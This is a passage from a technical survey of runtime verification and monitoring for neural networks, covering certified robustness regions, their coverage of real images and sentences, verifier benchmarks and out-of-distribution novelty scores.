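
Image classifiers are different because the program doesn't know the right output. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) points out that an output check needs constraints on the outputs, and that image classification has none. Certified balls around labelled training images seem to fill this gap.

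Suppose a verifier has proved that the network answers "stop sign" everywhere in a ball around a training image with that label. When a new image falls in the ball, the lookup has already found the training image, so the program can return its stored label without running the network. When a new image falls in no ball, the system uses its fallback. The network's answer therefore never affects what the system does, and the proof shows only that the network would have agreed with the lookup.

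The network would still be needed if it produced more than the label, such as the position of the sign. If the regions lay in a hidden layer, the program would also still have to run the earlier layers before it could look anything up.

Returning the stored label is correct only if the true label stays the same throughout the ball. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image in four standard datasets to the closest training image with a different label. They used the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest difference in any single pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

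| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest gap within training set | Smallest gap, test to training | Training gap ÷ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

The usual radius is the one researchers typically use in experiments with altered images. Yang and colleagues summarise the gaps as three to seven times this radius, although the ratio for Restricted ImageNet is much larger. They set aside a few duplicate or very noisy images (three out of 73,257 for SVHN). Every gap is more than twice the radius, so balls of the usual size around training images with different labels never overlap, and the lookup can't return conflicting labels.

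### What the gaps leave open

The measurements cover only images in the datasets. Tramèr and colleagues created new images by editing test digits. For each test digit, their program found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and made the test digit more like it within a fixed limit. An edited image counted as a success if at least 70% of the human judges gave it the same new label.

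| Largest change per pixel | Successes, automatic edits | Successes, edits by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Both limits are well below 0.737, the smallest gap between real MNIST digits. Balls of radius 0.3 around digits of different classes can't overlap, yet people saw a different digit in at least a fifth of the edited images. So a wide gap between examples doesn't make the true label constant around each one. A constant label is more plausible at the usual MNIST radius of 0.1, but the gap doesn't prove it there either.

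The smallest gap in a sample also tends to shrink as the sample grows. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reports smallest gaps of 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10, using 10,000 images from each. Yang and colleagues found smaller gaps in the full training sets, probably because more images give more chances for a close pair. For German traffic signs, Risse and colleagues found a gap of only 0.07, so a radius of 0.3, which looks reasonable for digits, would be far too large.

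The choice of distance measure also matters. MNIST digits of different classes are about three times as far apart as different classes in Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, when distance is measured by the largest change in any pixel. Tiny ImageNet has the larger gap in straight-line distance, at 5.24 compared with 3.03 for MNIST. An engineer therefore has to justify a radius separately for each dataset and distance measure.

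A lookup also needs a training image of the *same* class close to the new image, but Yang and colleagues measured only distances between different classes. Even with a gap of 0.212 between CIFAR-10 classes, a new dog photograph could lie 0.3 from every dog in the training set. A ball of radius 0.031 around each training image would then miss it. The separation results support the stored label when the lookup finds a match, but they don't show how often it will find one.

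Yang and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists if all possible images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. It chooses the class with the smallest distance to the input,

$$g(x)=\arg\min_i\ \mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(i)}\big),$$

where $\mathcal X^{(i)}$ contains every possible image of class $i$. An input less than $r$ from an image of its own class must be more than $r$ from every other class, so $g$ gives the right label. This ideal classifier is itself a lookup, but it needs all possible images, and a training set contains only some of them. A network is useful because it can give the right answer far from any stored example, which is exactly where the balls provide no proof.

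### Computing a certificate for the current input

A system can try to make a new proof for each input instead of looking up an old one. It draws a ball around the image it has just received and tries to prove that the network gives the same answer everywhere inside. An output check can't establish this because the claim covers images that the network hasn't received. The proof is useful when an attacker may have altered the image slightly, because an original inside the ball must have the same predicted label.

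Liu and colleagues use such proofs to decide which inputs to accept. An input's robustness radius is the radius of the largest ball around it in which the network's answer stays constant. They observed that this radius is usually larger for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones. Their check therefore accepts an image only if a verifier can prove that the answer is constant within a chosen distance of it. This takes one call to the verifier, while finding the radius takes a series of calls.

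Exact verification took 11 seconds per call on average, even for a network of about 100 units. An approximate verifier took about 0.24 seconds, and its radii were 44% to 100% of the exact ones, except for a few that were zero. A controller that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds per step, so even the approximate call takes about twelve times as long as a step.

On a larger MNIST network, a threshold of 0.01 rejected 3% of correctly classified digits and 75% of misclassified ones. The network was 98.62% accurate, so it would misclassify about 138 of 10,000 digits. The check would reject about 104 of these mistakes, along with about 296 correct answers. The error rate among accepted digits would fall from 1.4% to about 0.4%, but the system would discard almost three right answers for every wrong one. The two rejection rates were measured on only 100 digits of each kind.

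The check also rejected every image from the two attacks that search for the smallest possible change. It did much worse on CIFAR-10. For one network, correctly classified photographs and those altered by a simpler attack had the same average radius, 0.0017.

An attacker who knows about the check could look for a wrong answer with a large radius. To counter this, Liu and colleagues propose also testing whether the radii of recent inputs still follow a normal distribution. But their combined rule accepts an input if either its radius is large enough or the distribution hardly changes, so a wrong answer with a large radius passes regardless of the extra test.

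### Cheaper certificates

Tobler and colleagues reduce the runtime cost by doing most of the work in advance. For each pair of labels $i$ and $j$, they compute a bound $L_{i,j}$ on how quickly the difference between the two scores can change as the input moves. The answer $j$ is constant within distance $\varepsilon$ if its lead over every other label is large enough:

$$f(x)_j-f(x)_i>\varepsilon L_{i,j}\quad\text{for every } i\ne j.$$

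Suppose "stop" scores 4.0, "yield" scores 2.5, and the difference between them can change by at most 3 per unit of distance. Within a distance of 0.4, the lead of 1.5 can shrink by at most 1.2, so "stop" stays ahead. Within 0.6, it could shrink by as much as 1.8, so the program does not issue a certificate.

The program needs only the scores and the stored bounds, so this is an output check. It takes about 8 milliseconds per output, whatever the size of the network. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Tobler and colleagues also proved the certifier's code correct for networks that use exact real arithmetic. They had found serious bugs in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. In one test, that certifier reported that 98.42% of 10,000 digits were both correctly classified and robust, but Tobler and colleagues could change the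 network's answer for 8,682 of them within the supposedly safe distance.

Randomized smoothing works with much larger networks but needs many runs. In the ImageNet experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, each photograph took 2,000 runs, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. Their faster rule adds random noise to the image once and approves the label if the network's confidence in it exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Certifying the label then takes one run instead of 1,950, for a total of 51.

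To set $\lambda$, they run the full certificate on a sample of 200 to 500 unlabelled images. Only images that fail the full certificate can lead to a false approval, so they choose the lowest threshold at which the rule rarely approves such images. "Rarely" has to be stricter than the promised 5%, because an attacker may alter future images. For noise of strength $\sigma$ and alterations up to distance $r$, the limit on the sample is

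$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-\frac r\sigma\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $r=0.14$, this gives 2.7%, and the measured rate of false approvals was 2.29%.

The limit falls quickly as the radius grows. At $r=0.5$ it is 0.41%, and the rule approved 29% of the photographs, while the full certificate approved 55%. At $r=0.75$ the limit is 0.08%. The method counts one extra false approval as a precaution, so with 500 sample images the estimated rate can't go below $1/501\approx0.2\%$. No useful threshold meets the limit, which explains why Zargarbashi and colleagues report no result for the rule at that radius.

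A system can also apply the faster rule first and run the full certificate only on images the rule rejects. At $r=0.14$ this took an average of 829 runs per photograph, while the full certificate alone took about 2.4 times as many. The approval rate was 72.35%, slightly above the full certificate's 70.06%, because the faster rule approves some images that the full certificate would reject. The combined method therefore has only the faster rule's average guarantee, even though many of its approvals come from the stronger full certificate.

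Stored regions can also speed up new certificates. Many verifiers push a ball through the network one layer at a time, computing at each layer a shape that contains every value the ball can produce. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) store boxes at a hidden layer for which they have already proved that the remaining layers always give the same label. If the shape for a new ball fits inside a stored box, the verifier can stop. Boxes built from MNIST training digits contained the shapes for up to 57.6% of the balls of radius 0.05 around test digits, and 65.2% when the boxes could also have slanted cuts. The verifier finished the proof attempt as usual for the rest.

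This avoids the redundancy of the labelled balls, since the early layers do real work before the lookup. The time saved is modest, however. If each of $L$ layers takes equally long and a share $\rho$ of the balls match at layer $k$, the saving before overheads is

$$\rho\,\frac{L-k}{L}.$$

If 60% of cases match at the fourth of five layers, the saving is 12%. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) derive this relation in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* and find that match rates vary widely between networks, with no speed-up in some cases. A box that must contain many different shapes often becomes too large for the verifier to prove anything about it. Their program decides whether and where to use stored boxes, and was on average 1.13 times as fast as the existing method.

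### A stable answer can still be wrong

A network that labels every image "7" has an infinite robustness radius at every input. It would pass any of these runtime certificates and still mislabel about nine digits in ten. A new input has no known label to check the output against, so the mistake would not be visible there.

Real networks fall between this extreme and the ideal. Tobler and colleagues certified 46.12% of CIFAR-10 test images, but only 35.95% of all test images were both certified and correctly classified. The network was right on about 78% of the certified images and about 40% of the rest. Stability is therefore useful but only statistical evidence of correctness here, even though the proof of stability is exact. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) reports that a certificate can also pass while the task fails in neural interfaces, which decode a person's intentions from recorded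 nerve or brain signals.

Training a classifier for larger certified balls can make its stability weaker evidence that an output is correct. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier with a certified radius of 0.4 on all 100 of the digits they had edited automatically under the same limit. It kept the original label for 96% of them but agreed with the human judges on only 63%. A runtime check that required stability would have favoured many answers that people considered wrong.

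If a labelled training image lies inside the ball certified around a new image, the network must give both images the same answer, and the stored label shows whether that answer is right for the training image. Concluding that it is also right for the new image again assumes that the two images have the same true label, and under that assumption the program could have copied the stored label without computing a certificate.

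## How many real inputs fall inside certified regions

A membership test that answers no to every input is sound, fast and useless. The test keeps the network in use only when real inputs land in the certified set, so its value depends on the coverage

$$\Pr(X\in C),$$

where $X$ is an input the system meets in operation. An engineer can estimate this by running the test on recorded inputs and counting how often it returns yes, which requires no labels. For small controllers the answer can be encouraging, since certified regions filled most of the input volume in the FEARL robots. For images and text, a computer can search the regions quickly enough, but the regions that verifiers can prove are small compared with the differences between one real input and the next.

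### Why volume is a poor guide

A square of side 0.1 fills $0.1^2=10^{-2}$ of the unit square. In 30 dimensions, a cube with the same side fills $10^{-30}$ of the unit cube, so it would take $10^{30}$ of them to cover it. A cube that fills 1% of the space has a side of 0.86 in 30 dimensions and 0.9985 in 3,072 dimensions.

Real data are concentrated, so these numbers don't rule out the exact test, as they would if inputs were spread evenly. Suppose each input consists of 30 equal numbers between 0 and 1, so that every input lies on the diagonal from $(0,\dots,0)$ to $(1,\dots,1)$. Ten cubes of side 0.1, placed corner to corner along the diagonal, contain every input, although they fill only $10^{-29}$ of the unit cube.

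Concentration helps only if the new input is close to a certified region in every coordinate at once. Take two photographs of the same motionless scene, each made of 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and suppose that camera noise makes the values differ by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.01. One value stays within 0.031, a usual radius for small photographs, with a probability of about 99.81%. All of them do so with a probability of

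$$0.9981^{3072}\approx0.3\%.$$

A certified ball of that radius around the first photograph would nearly always miss the second, even though the two look the same.

### Certified cubes around sentences

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, measured how many sentences certified regions contain. They studied filters that pick out questions a chatbot should handle with care, using one dataset with questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and another with medical questions. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a small classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden units decides whether the sentence is a sensitive question. The classifier was about 94% accurate on both test sets.

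A cube surrounds each of 3,400 machine-identity questions and 989 medical questions, extending $\varepsilon$ in both directions along every axis. ERAN, a verifier that relies on approximations, tried to prove that the classifier recognises everything in each cube as a sensitive question.

They then used a program to generate 144,500 and 11,209 variants of the original sentences, through edits such as swapping letters, deleting words and changing tenses. For the medical questions, the program also used Polyjuice, a tool that rewrites whole sentences. The last column below shows the share of variants that fell inside at least one cube.

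| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Volume of each cube | Cubes proved | Variants inside a cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine identity | 0.005 | $10^{-60}$ | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Machine identity | 0.05 | $10^{-30}$ | 0% | 38.47% |
| Medical | 0.005 | $10^{-60}$ | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical | 0.05 | $10^{-30}$ | 5% | 28.49% |

Almost all of the small cubes have a proof, but the 989 medical ones contain only ten variants in total. The large cubes contain many more variants but almost never have a proof. Casadio and colleagues call this the trade-off between verifiability (the share of regions proved) and generalisability (the share of new sentences inside the regions).

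Some of the failures came from ERAN's approximations, since Marabou, a complete verifier, verified 37.96% of the large medical cubes. For machine identity it verified only 1.79%, so most of those cubes probably contain real counterexamples, unless Marabou ran out of time on them.

Merging sentences into bigger regions made verification harder. A single box around all the sensitive questions, trimmed to exclude known sentences of the other kind, contained 50.91% of the machine-identity variants and 37.13% of the medical ones, but ERAN could not verify the box for either dataset. When Casadio and colleagues grouped the sentences into 50 to 250 clusters and drew a box around each, ERAN verified at most 4.08% of the boxes.

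### Boxes built from variants

A cube extends equally far in every direction, but rewording a sentence moves its embedding farther in some directions than in others. Casadio and colleagues therefore also generated several variants of each sentence and took the smallest box that contained all their embeddings. They first rotated the coordinates to line up with the directions in which the embeddings vary most, which makes the boxes tighter. A membership test has to apply the same rotation to a new embedding before comparing coordinates.

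They also retrained the classifier with adversarial training, which searches each box for the point where the classifier does worst and then trains the classifier on it. The following results use Marabou, with boxes built from word-level variants for machine identity and from Polyjuice variants for the medical questions.

| | Cubes, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | Boxes from variants | Same boxes, adversarially trained classifier |
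|---|---|---|---|
| Machine identity, proved | 1.79% | 11.69% | 45.12% |
| Machine identity, variants inside | 38.47% | 47.67% | 47.67% |
| Medical, proved | 37.96% | 61.57% | 82.24% |
| Medical, variants inside | 28.49% | 28.74% | 28.74% |

Marabou proved more of the boxes than of the cubes in both cases, although the machine-identity boxes have about the same average volume as the cubes and the medical boxes are on average 200 times as large. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. Adversarial training lowered test accuracy by about one percentage point. Simply adding the variants to the training data instead reduced the proved share of medical boxes from 61.57% to 38.22%. After adversarial training, switching the verifier to α,β-CROWN raised the medical share from 82.24% to 88.41%.

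The machine-identity boxes together fill about $6\times10^{-23}$ of the volume of the box that encloses the whole dataset, but they contain nearly half of the variants. The single trimmed box has about $2\times10^{16}$ times their combined volume but contains only three percentage points more of the variants.

### The containment figures are not coverage

The share of variants inside the boxes does not depend on the classifier or the verifier. It counts every box, proved or not, so it stays at 47.67% when the share of boxes proved rises from 11.69% to 45.12%. A membership test could use only the proved boxes. If these held a typical share of the variants, the test would accept about $0.4767\times0.4512\approx22\%$ of all variants, but the proved boxes may well be smaller and contain fewer.

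In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only proved boxes. They used a wider mix of variants, including rewordings by the chatbot Vicuna. Before building the boxes, they discarded variants whose embeddings were too unlike the original's. Marabou proved 21.89% of the machine-identity boxes and 73.47% of the medical ones, and the proved boxes contained 21.65% and 70.6% of the variants, respectively.

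The numbers in each pair are close probably because the experiment tested the same sentences that were used to build the boxes. It tested 44,013 and 15,530 variants, exactly as many as Casadio and colleagues had generated to build them. A box always contains the points it was drawn around, so the share of variants inside proved boxes would be close to the share of boxes proved, even if no new question ever fell inside one.

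The earlier figures may be optimistic too, because every test sentence was a variant of a sentence that already had a region around it. An unfamiliar medical question, asked in someone's own words, may have an embedding much farther from any region. A fair estimate of coverage would test sentences written independently by other people, and only against proved boxes.

A sentence inside a proved box can also have the wrong meaning. "You a chump", a variant of the insult "Are you a chump?", fell inside a box proved for machine-identity questions, so the classifier provably treats it as a question about being a machine. In the worst case, 3 of the 3,400 boxes contained such a sentence. The harm here is mild because the chatbot would only give a cautious reply to an insult. But if the boxes certified sentences as harmless, the same kind of mistake could let a dangerous request through.

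The proof starts at the embedding, so it doesn't verify the language model that computes the embedding. A larger model doesn't necessarily help. With an embedding model of 2.7 billion parameters instead of 22 million, Marabou verified at most 11.63% of the machine-identity boxes and 24.92% of the medical ones.

### The convex hull of the training data

An engineer who doesn't want to choose a radius might try to certify the convex hull of the training set, which consists of all weighted averages of the training inputs. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) reports how many test images lie in this hull.

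They first tested pixels, using either a patch from the centre of each image or a smoothed, shrunken copy. The share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of pixel values grew, and became negligible long before that number reached the full image's total. They then tested the internal features of ResNet-18, an image network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They randomly picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 features the network computes for each image.

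| Dataset | Training images | In hull, 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

A short calculation explains the fall for points spread evenly through a ball. Let the training points $p_1,\dots,p_N$ lie in a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1 around the origin. For each $p_i$, draw the smaller ball that has the line from the origin to $p_i$ as a diameter. A point $x$ lies outside this smaller ball exactly when

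$$x\cdot p_i<x\cdot x.$$

If $x$ lay outside all the smaller balls, this inequality would hold for every $p_i$ and therefore for every weighted average of them. Then $x$ could not be such an average itself, because $x\cdot x$ is not less than $x\cdot x$. So every point of the hull lies in at least one of the smaller balls. Each has a radius of at most $\tfrac12$ and fills at most $2^{-d}$ of the large ball, which gives

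$$\Pr(x\in\text{hull})\le\frac{N}{2^d}.$$

With a million training points in 100 dimensions, the probability that a new point falls inside their convex hull is below $10^{-24}$. Balestriero and colleagues quote a theorem that this probability approaches 1 once there are more than $2^{d/2}/d$ training points in $d$ dimensions. This can't be right for a single new point, because the upper bound on the probability is still tiny just above that number. The threshold appears to belong to the related problem of whether all the points are corners of their common hull.

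When data are concentrated near a curve, small cubes around the training points can contain most new inputs, but the hull of the training points may still contain few of them. For example, if 100 training points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, their hull is a polygon with 100 corners, and a new point on the circle lies outside it unless it coincides with a corner. Balls of radius 0.032 around the same 100 points cover the whole circle. The balls only have to cover a one-dimensional curve, while the hull has to fill part of the two-dimensional plane that the curve bends through. In simulations with curves that bend through more dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues found that the number of training points needed to keep new points inside the hull grows exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve.

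A test for the hull of full-sized training images would thus send nearly every new image to the fallback, including the many that a good classifier labels correctly. With ten features, most images fall inside the hull, but that hull is hard to certify. The hull of a whole training set contains blends of cats and lorries, so no single label can be right throughout it. A separate hull for each class avoids some of these blends but is still a very large region to certify. The hull results don't rule out certified balls, since a ball around a training image near the edge of the hull extends beyond it, and a new image may lie only slightly outside the hull.

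### Methods that search for larger regions

A verifier that receives a fixed cube has to prove all of it or none of it. Preimage approximation avoids this by starting from the property and computing a set of inputs that is guaranteed to satisfy it. (The preimage is the set $P$ of all inputs on which the property holds.)

Suppose the braking controller gives each command a score and chooses the highest. Let $g(d,v)$ be the score for braking minus the best other score, so that the controller brakes wherever $g>0$. On the uncertified box $[20,60]\times[10,20]$, a verifier might find the linear lower bound

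$$g(d,v)\ge v-0.1d-16.$$

At $(60,10)$ the bound is $-12$, so it can't prove the property for the whole box. But it does prove the property wherever the right-hand side is positive, inside the triangle with corners $(20,18)$, $(20,20)$ and $(40,20)$. The triangle has an area of 20, or 5% of the box. It includes $(25,19)$, where the bound is 0.5, but excludes $(23,17)$, where it is $-1.3$. The method can then cut the box into smaller ones and compute a new bound for each. Bounds on smaller boxes are usually tighter, so the certified polytopes cover more of $P$.

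LEVIS, another search method, uses balls. A ball can extend only as far as the nearest counterexample, so a badly placed centre can leave safe space uncovered on the other side. LEVIS moves the centre to make room for a larger ball, and it can combine several balls to cover more of the safe set. If the controller braked only inside $R_1$, a ball centred at $(5,15)$ could have a radius of at most 5, while one centred at $(10,20)$ could have a radius of 10 and four times the area.

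Both methods can still become impractical when inputs have many dimensions. Cutting a box once along each of 30 axes produces more than a billion parts, so the program has to choose which parts to cut. An engineer who wants to cover more real inputs should start with the parts that contain the most recorded inputs, because the part that adds the most volume may contain none.

### The networks that verifiers can handle

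The number of parameters a verifier can handle depends heavily on how many inputs vary and on the design of the network. The 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe covers a wide range of input counts and network designs. The table gives the results of its winner, α,β-CROWN, on five sets of problems.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
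|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Digits and small photographs | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

Progress on small networks has been fast. Some of the aircraft problems originally took days, but three verifiers have now settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. One of them, Vibecheck, came second overall. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

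A settled problem adds to coverage only if the result is a proof. For the digits and small photographs, α,β-CROWN settled 152 of 180 problems, but 127 of those results were counterexamples. These shares also aren't typical of all regions, because contest organisers want hard problems. For the photographs in 100 classes, for example, the proposers had removed every region that a simple method could prove.

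The largest network in the contest, VGG-16, takes 150,528 input values and has 138 million parameters, more than the roughly 110 million in BERT, an older language model. But some of VGG-16's regions allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and later language models, are harder to verify than other networks of the same size. The contest includes two transformers that classify images, with just 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Their proposers cut them to two or three layers and replaced one kind of layer with a simpler one, and the resulting networks classify only about 60% of small photographs correctly.

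Networks trained for verification do better. One CIFAR-10 classifier had a standard accuracy of 83.54%. For 66.04% of the 10,000 test images (its certified accuracy), α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gives the correct label everywhere within $2/255$ of the image. At the more usual radius of $8/255\approx0.031$, the best certified accuracy was 35.49%. For a wider network at the smaller radius, 1,433 of the 10,000 proofs were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to more than 16 days of computing.

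Certified accuracy differs from coverage because the verifier drew these balls around the test images themselves. To do the same for new images while running, a system would need up to 1,000 seconds per image. A membership test instead checks whether a new image lies inside a ball proved earlier around some other image, and a certified accuracy of 66% places no lower limit on how often new images do.

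## How novelty scores work and what they measure

A novelty score assigns a number to every input, including the photographs and sentences that almost never fall in a certified region. Some scores depend on where the input lies among the training examples and others on the network's confidence in its answer, so an input can score high on one and low on another.

### Five kinds of score

A classifier turns an input $x$ into features $e(x)$, the numbers in its last hidden layer, and then into one number $f_k(x)$, called a logit, for each label $k$. The table gives the main scores, with signs chosen so that a higher value means a more unusual input. Many researchers use the opposite sign for some of them, including Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

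| Family | Score | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | $\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c)$ | the features are far from the average of every class |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | $\lVert e(x)-e(t_{(k)})\rVert$ | fewer than $k$ training examples have similar features |
| Maximum softmax probability | $1-\max_k p_k(x)$ | no label clearly wins |
| Energy | $-T\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$ | all the logits are low |
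| Likelihood | $-\log p(x)$ | a model of the data gives $x$ a low density |

Here $\mu_c$ is the average of the features over the training examples of class $c$, $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, and $t_{(k)}$ is the training example with the $k$-th closest features.

The Mahalanobis distance extends a simple test for a single number. If a feature follows a bell curve, about 99.7% of its values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, so a value further out is suspicious. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that testing each feature separately misses odd combinations. Suppose two features both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. Both values in the pair $(1.5,-1.5)$ are within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean, but the pair's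 squared Mahalanobis distance is $2\times1.5^2/(1-0.9)=45$, compared with $2\times1.5^2/(1+0.9)\approx2.4$ for $(1.5,1.5)$.

The braking controller's score is the nearest-neighbour score with $k=1$ and the raw inputs as features. With $k=2$, the input $(12,21)$ would score 10.44 instead of 2.24, because only one training point lies close to it. A larger $k$ prevents a single odd training example from giving every input near it a low novelty score.

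The softmax function turns logits into numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Logits of 4, 2.5 and 1 for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit" give "stop" a probability of 0.79, so the score is 0.21. Subtracting 3 from every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, since they depend only on the differences between logits. But the energy score, with $T=1$, rises from $-4.24$ to $-1.24$. The energy score can therefore detect an input with low logits for every label, even when one label is well ahead of the others.

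Softmax probabilities can be close to 1 for absurd inputs. When Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, it assigned a digit to about 4,000 of them with a probability above 0.95. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T=3$ before applying softmax spreads the probabilities out. Rejecting every image whose top probability was below 0.6 then removed much of the clothing but kept the digits. An engineer who doesn't know what strange inputs will look like can't check a choice of $T$ this way.

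### Setting the threshold

To set $\tau$, an engineer scores held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used to fit the score. With 1,000 held-out examples and a target of accepting 95%, $\tau$ is the 950th smallest score. The check will then reject about 5% of future inputs from that source. This would be true even if the score were a random number, so meeting the target is not evidence that the score detects novel inputs.

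The share of unfamiliar inputs that the check accepts depends on which ones it receives. Researchers estimate this share using a second dataset chosen to represent out-of-distribution (OOD) data. A common measure, FPR@95, is the share of this second dataset that the check accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar data.

Another measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. The name stands for the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as $\tau$ varies. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, give an equivalent definition in terms of pairs. With the sign used here, it is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting half:

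$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr\big(s(X_{\text{out}})>s(X_{\text{in}})\big)+\tfrac12\Pr\big(s(X_{\text{out}})=s(X_{\text{in}})\big).$$

If three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A novelty score can have a high AUROC and still miss a group of OOD inputs at every useful threshold. Suppose 10% of the OOD inputs score lower than every familiar input and the other 90% score higher than every familiar input. The AUROC is 0.9, but any threshold that accepts even one familiar input also accepts that 10%. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are. If they make up one input in 1,000, a check that catches all of them and rejects 5% of the familiar inputs will produce about 50 false alarms for every real detection.

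### Changing the coordinates

If speed is measured in km/h and $\tau$ stays at 3, the score check in the braking example rejects both $(12,21)$, with a score of 4.12, and $(23,17)$, with a score of 3.74. The second input differs from its nearest neighbour by 1 metre and 1 m/s, or 3.6 km/h, so its score rises from 1.41 to $\sqrt{1^2+3.6^2}\approx3.74$. The certified boxes convert exactly, to $[0,20]\times[36,108]$ and $[20,60]\times[72,108]$.

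An engineer who changed the unit would normally change the threshold too, and $\tau=4.2$ would accept both inputs again. But changing the unit can also reverse which of two inputs scores higher, and a new threshold can't fix that. In metres and m/s, $(55,28)$ scores 25.18 and $(50,5)$ scores 28.28. With distance in feet and speed still in m/s, the scores are 82.1 and 68.6. When distance is in metres, a threshold between the two scores accepts only $(55,28)$, which has a proof, but when distance is in feet, such a threshold accepts only $(50,5)$, which has no proof.

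The Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem. A change of unit multiplies a value, its mean and its standard deviation by the same factor, which cancels out. But a change of coordinates that stretches some parts of the scale more than others affects both the Mahalanobis distance and likelihood scores.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, study such changes. Density measures how much probability is packed into a small interval or volume, so it falls wherever the new coordinates spread the points out. For a single number $x$ and an invertible function $g$, the new density is

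$$p_{\text{new}}(g(x))=\frac{p(x)}{|g'(x)|}.$$

Suppose an engineer describes a vehicle's motion by its stopping distance $z=v^2/16$, at a deceleration of $8\ \text{m/s}^2$, instead of its speed $v$. If the density of speeds is 0.04 at 12 m/s and 0.06 at 24 m/s, the slower speed looks more novel. Converting these to densities of stopping distance means dividing by the derivative $dz/dv=v/8$, which gives $0.04\times8/12\approx0.027$ and $0.06\times8/24=0.02$. The faster speed now looks more novel, although the vehicle and the data are the same. Membership in a certified region does not change, because the condition $10\le v\le30$ becomes $6.25\le z\le56.25$, which describes the same states.

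Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for data with a positive density on a convex region, some change of coordinates makes the density equal everywhere, so it can't single out any input as strange. Another change, which alters only one coordinate, can produce almost any desired ranking of the inputs. Better training doesn't help, because these results hold even when the model's density exactly matches the true density.

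One reply is that people don't choose coordinates at random, and that pixel values or learned features may suit the task well. Le Lan and Dinh accept that the choice of coordinates can add useful knowledge, but they object that engineers rarely state or justify this assumption, even though whether an input is judged novel depends on it.

### Better models of the data can be worse detectors

Likelihood scores also fail in practice. Le Lan and Dinh cite several experiments in which models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs failed to flag SVHN house numbers as outliers. Part of the problem is that even an accurate density does not measure whether an input is an outlier.

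Li and colleagues show this with two bell curves of standard deviation 1. The familiar data have mean 0 and the OOD data have mean 2. A model with the correct mean of 0 ranks inputs by their distance from 0, so $-2$ and $2$ get the same novelty score, although $2$ is far more likely to be OOD. A model with a very negative mean fits the data badly, but it ranks larger numbers as stranger, which is the best possible order here. The AUROC is about 0.855 for the first model and approaches 0.921 for the second as its mean decreases.

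The same thing happened with image features. Li and colleagues modelled the features of an ImageNet classifier with one Gaussian distribution per class, the model behind the Mahalanobis distance. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix, the model fitted the familiar data less well, but detection of images from unfamiliar classes steadily improved.

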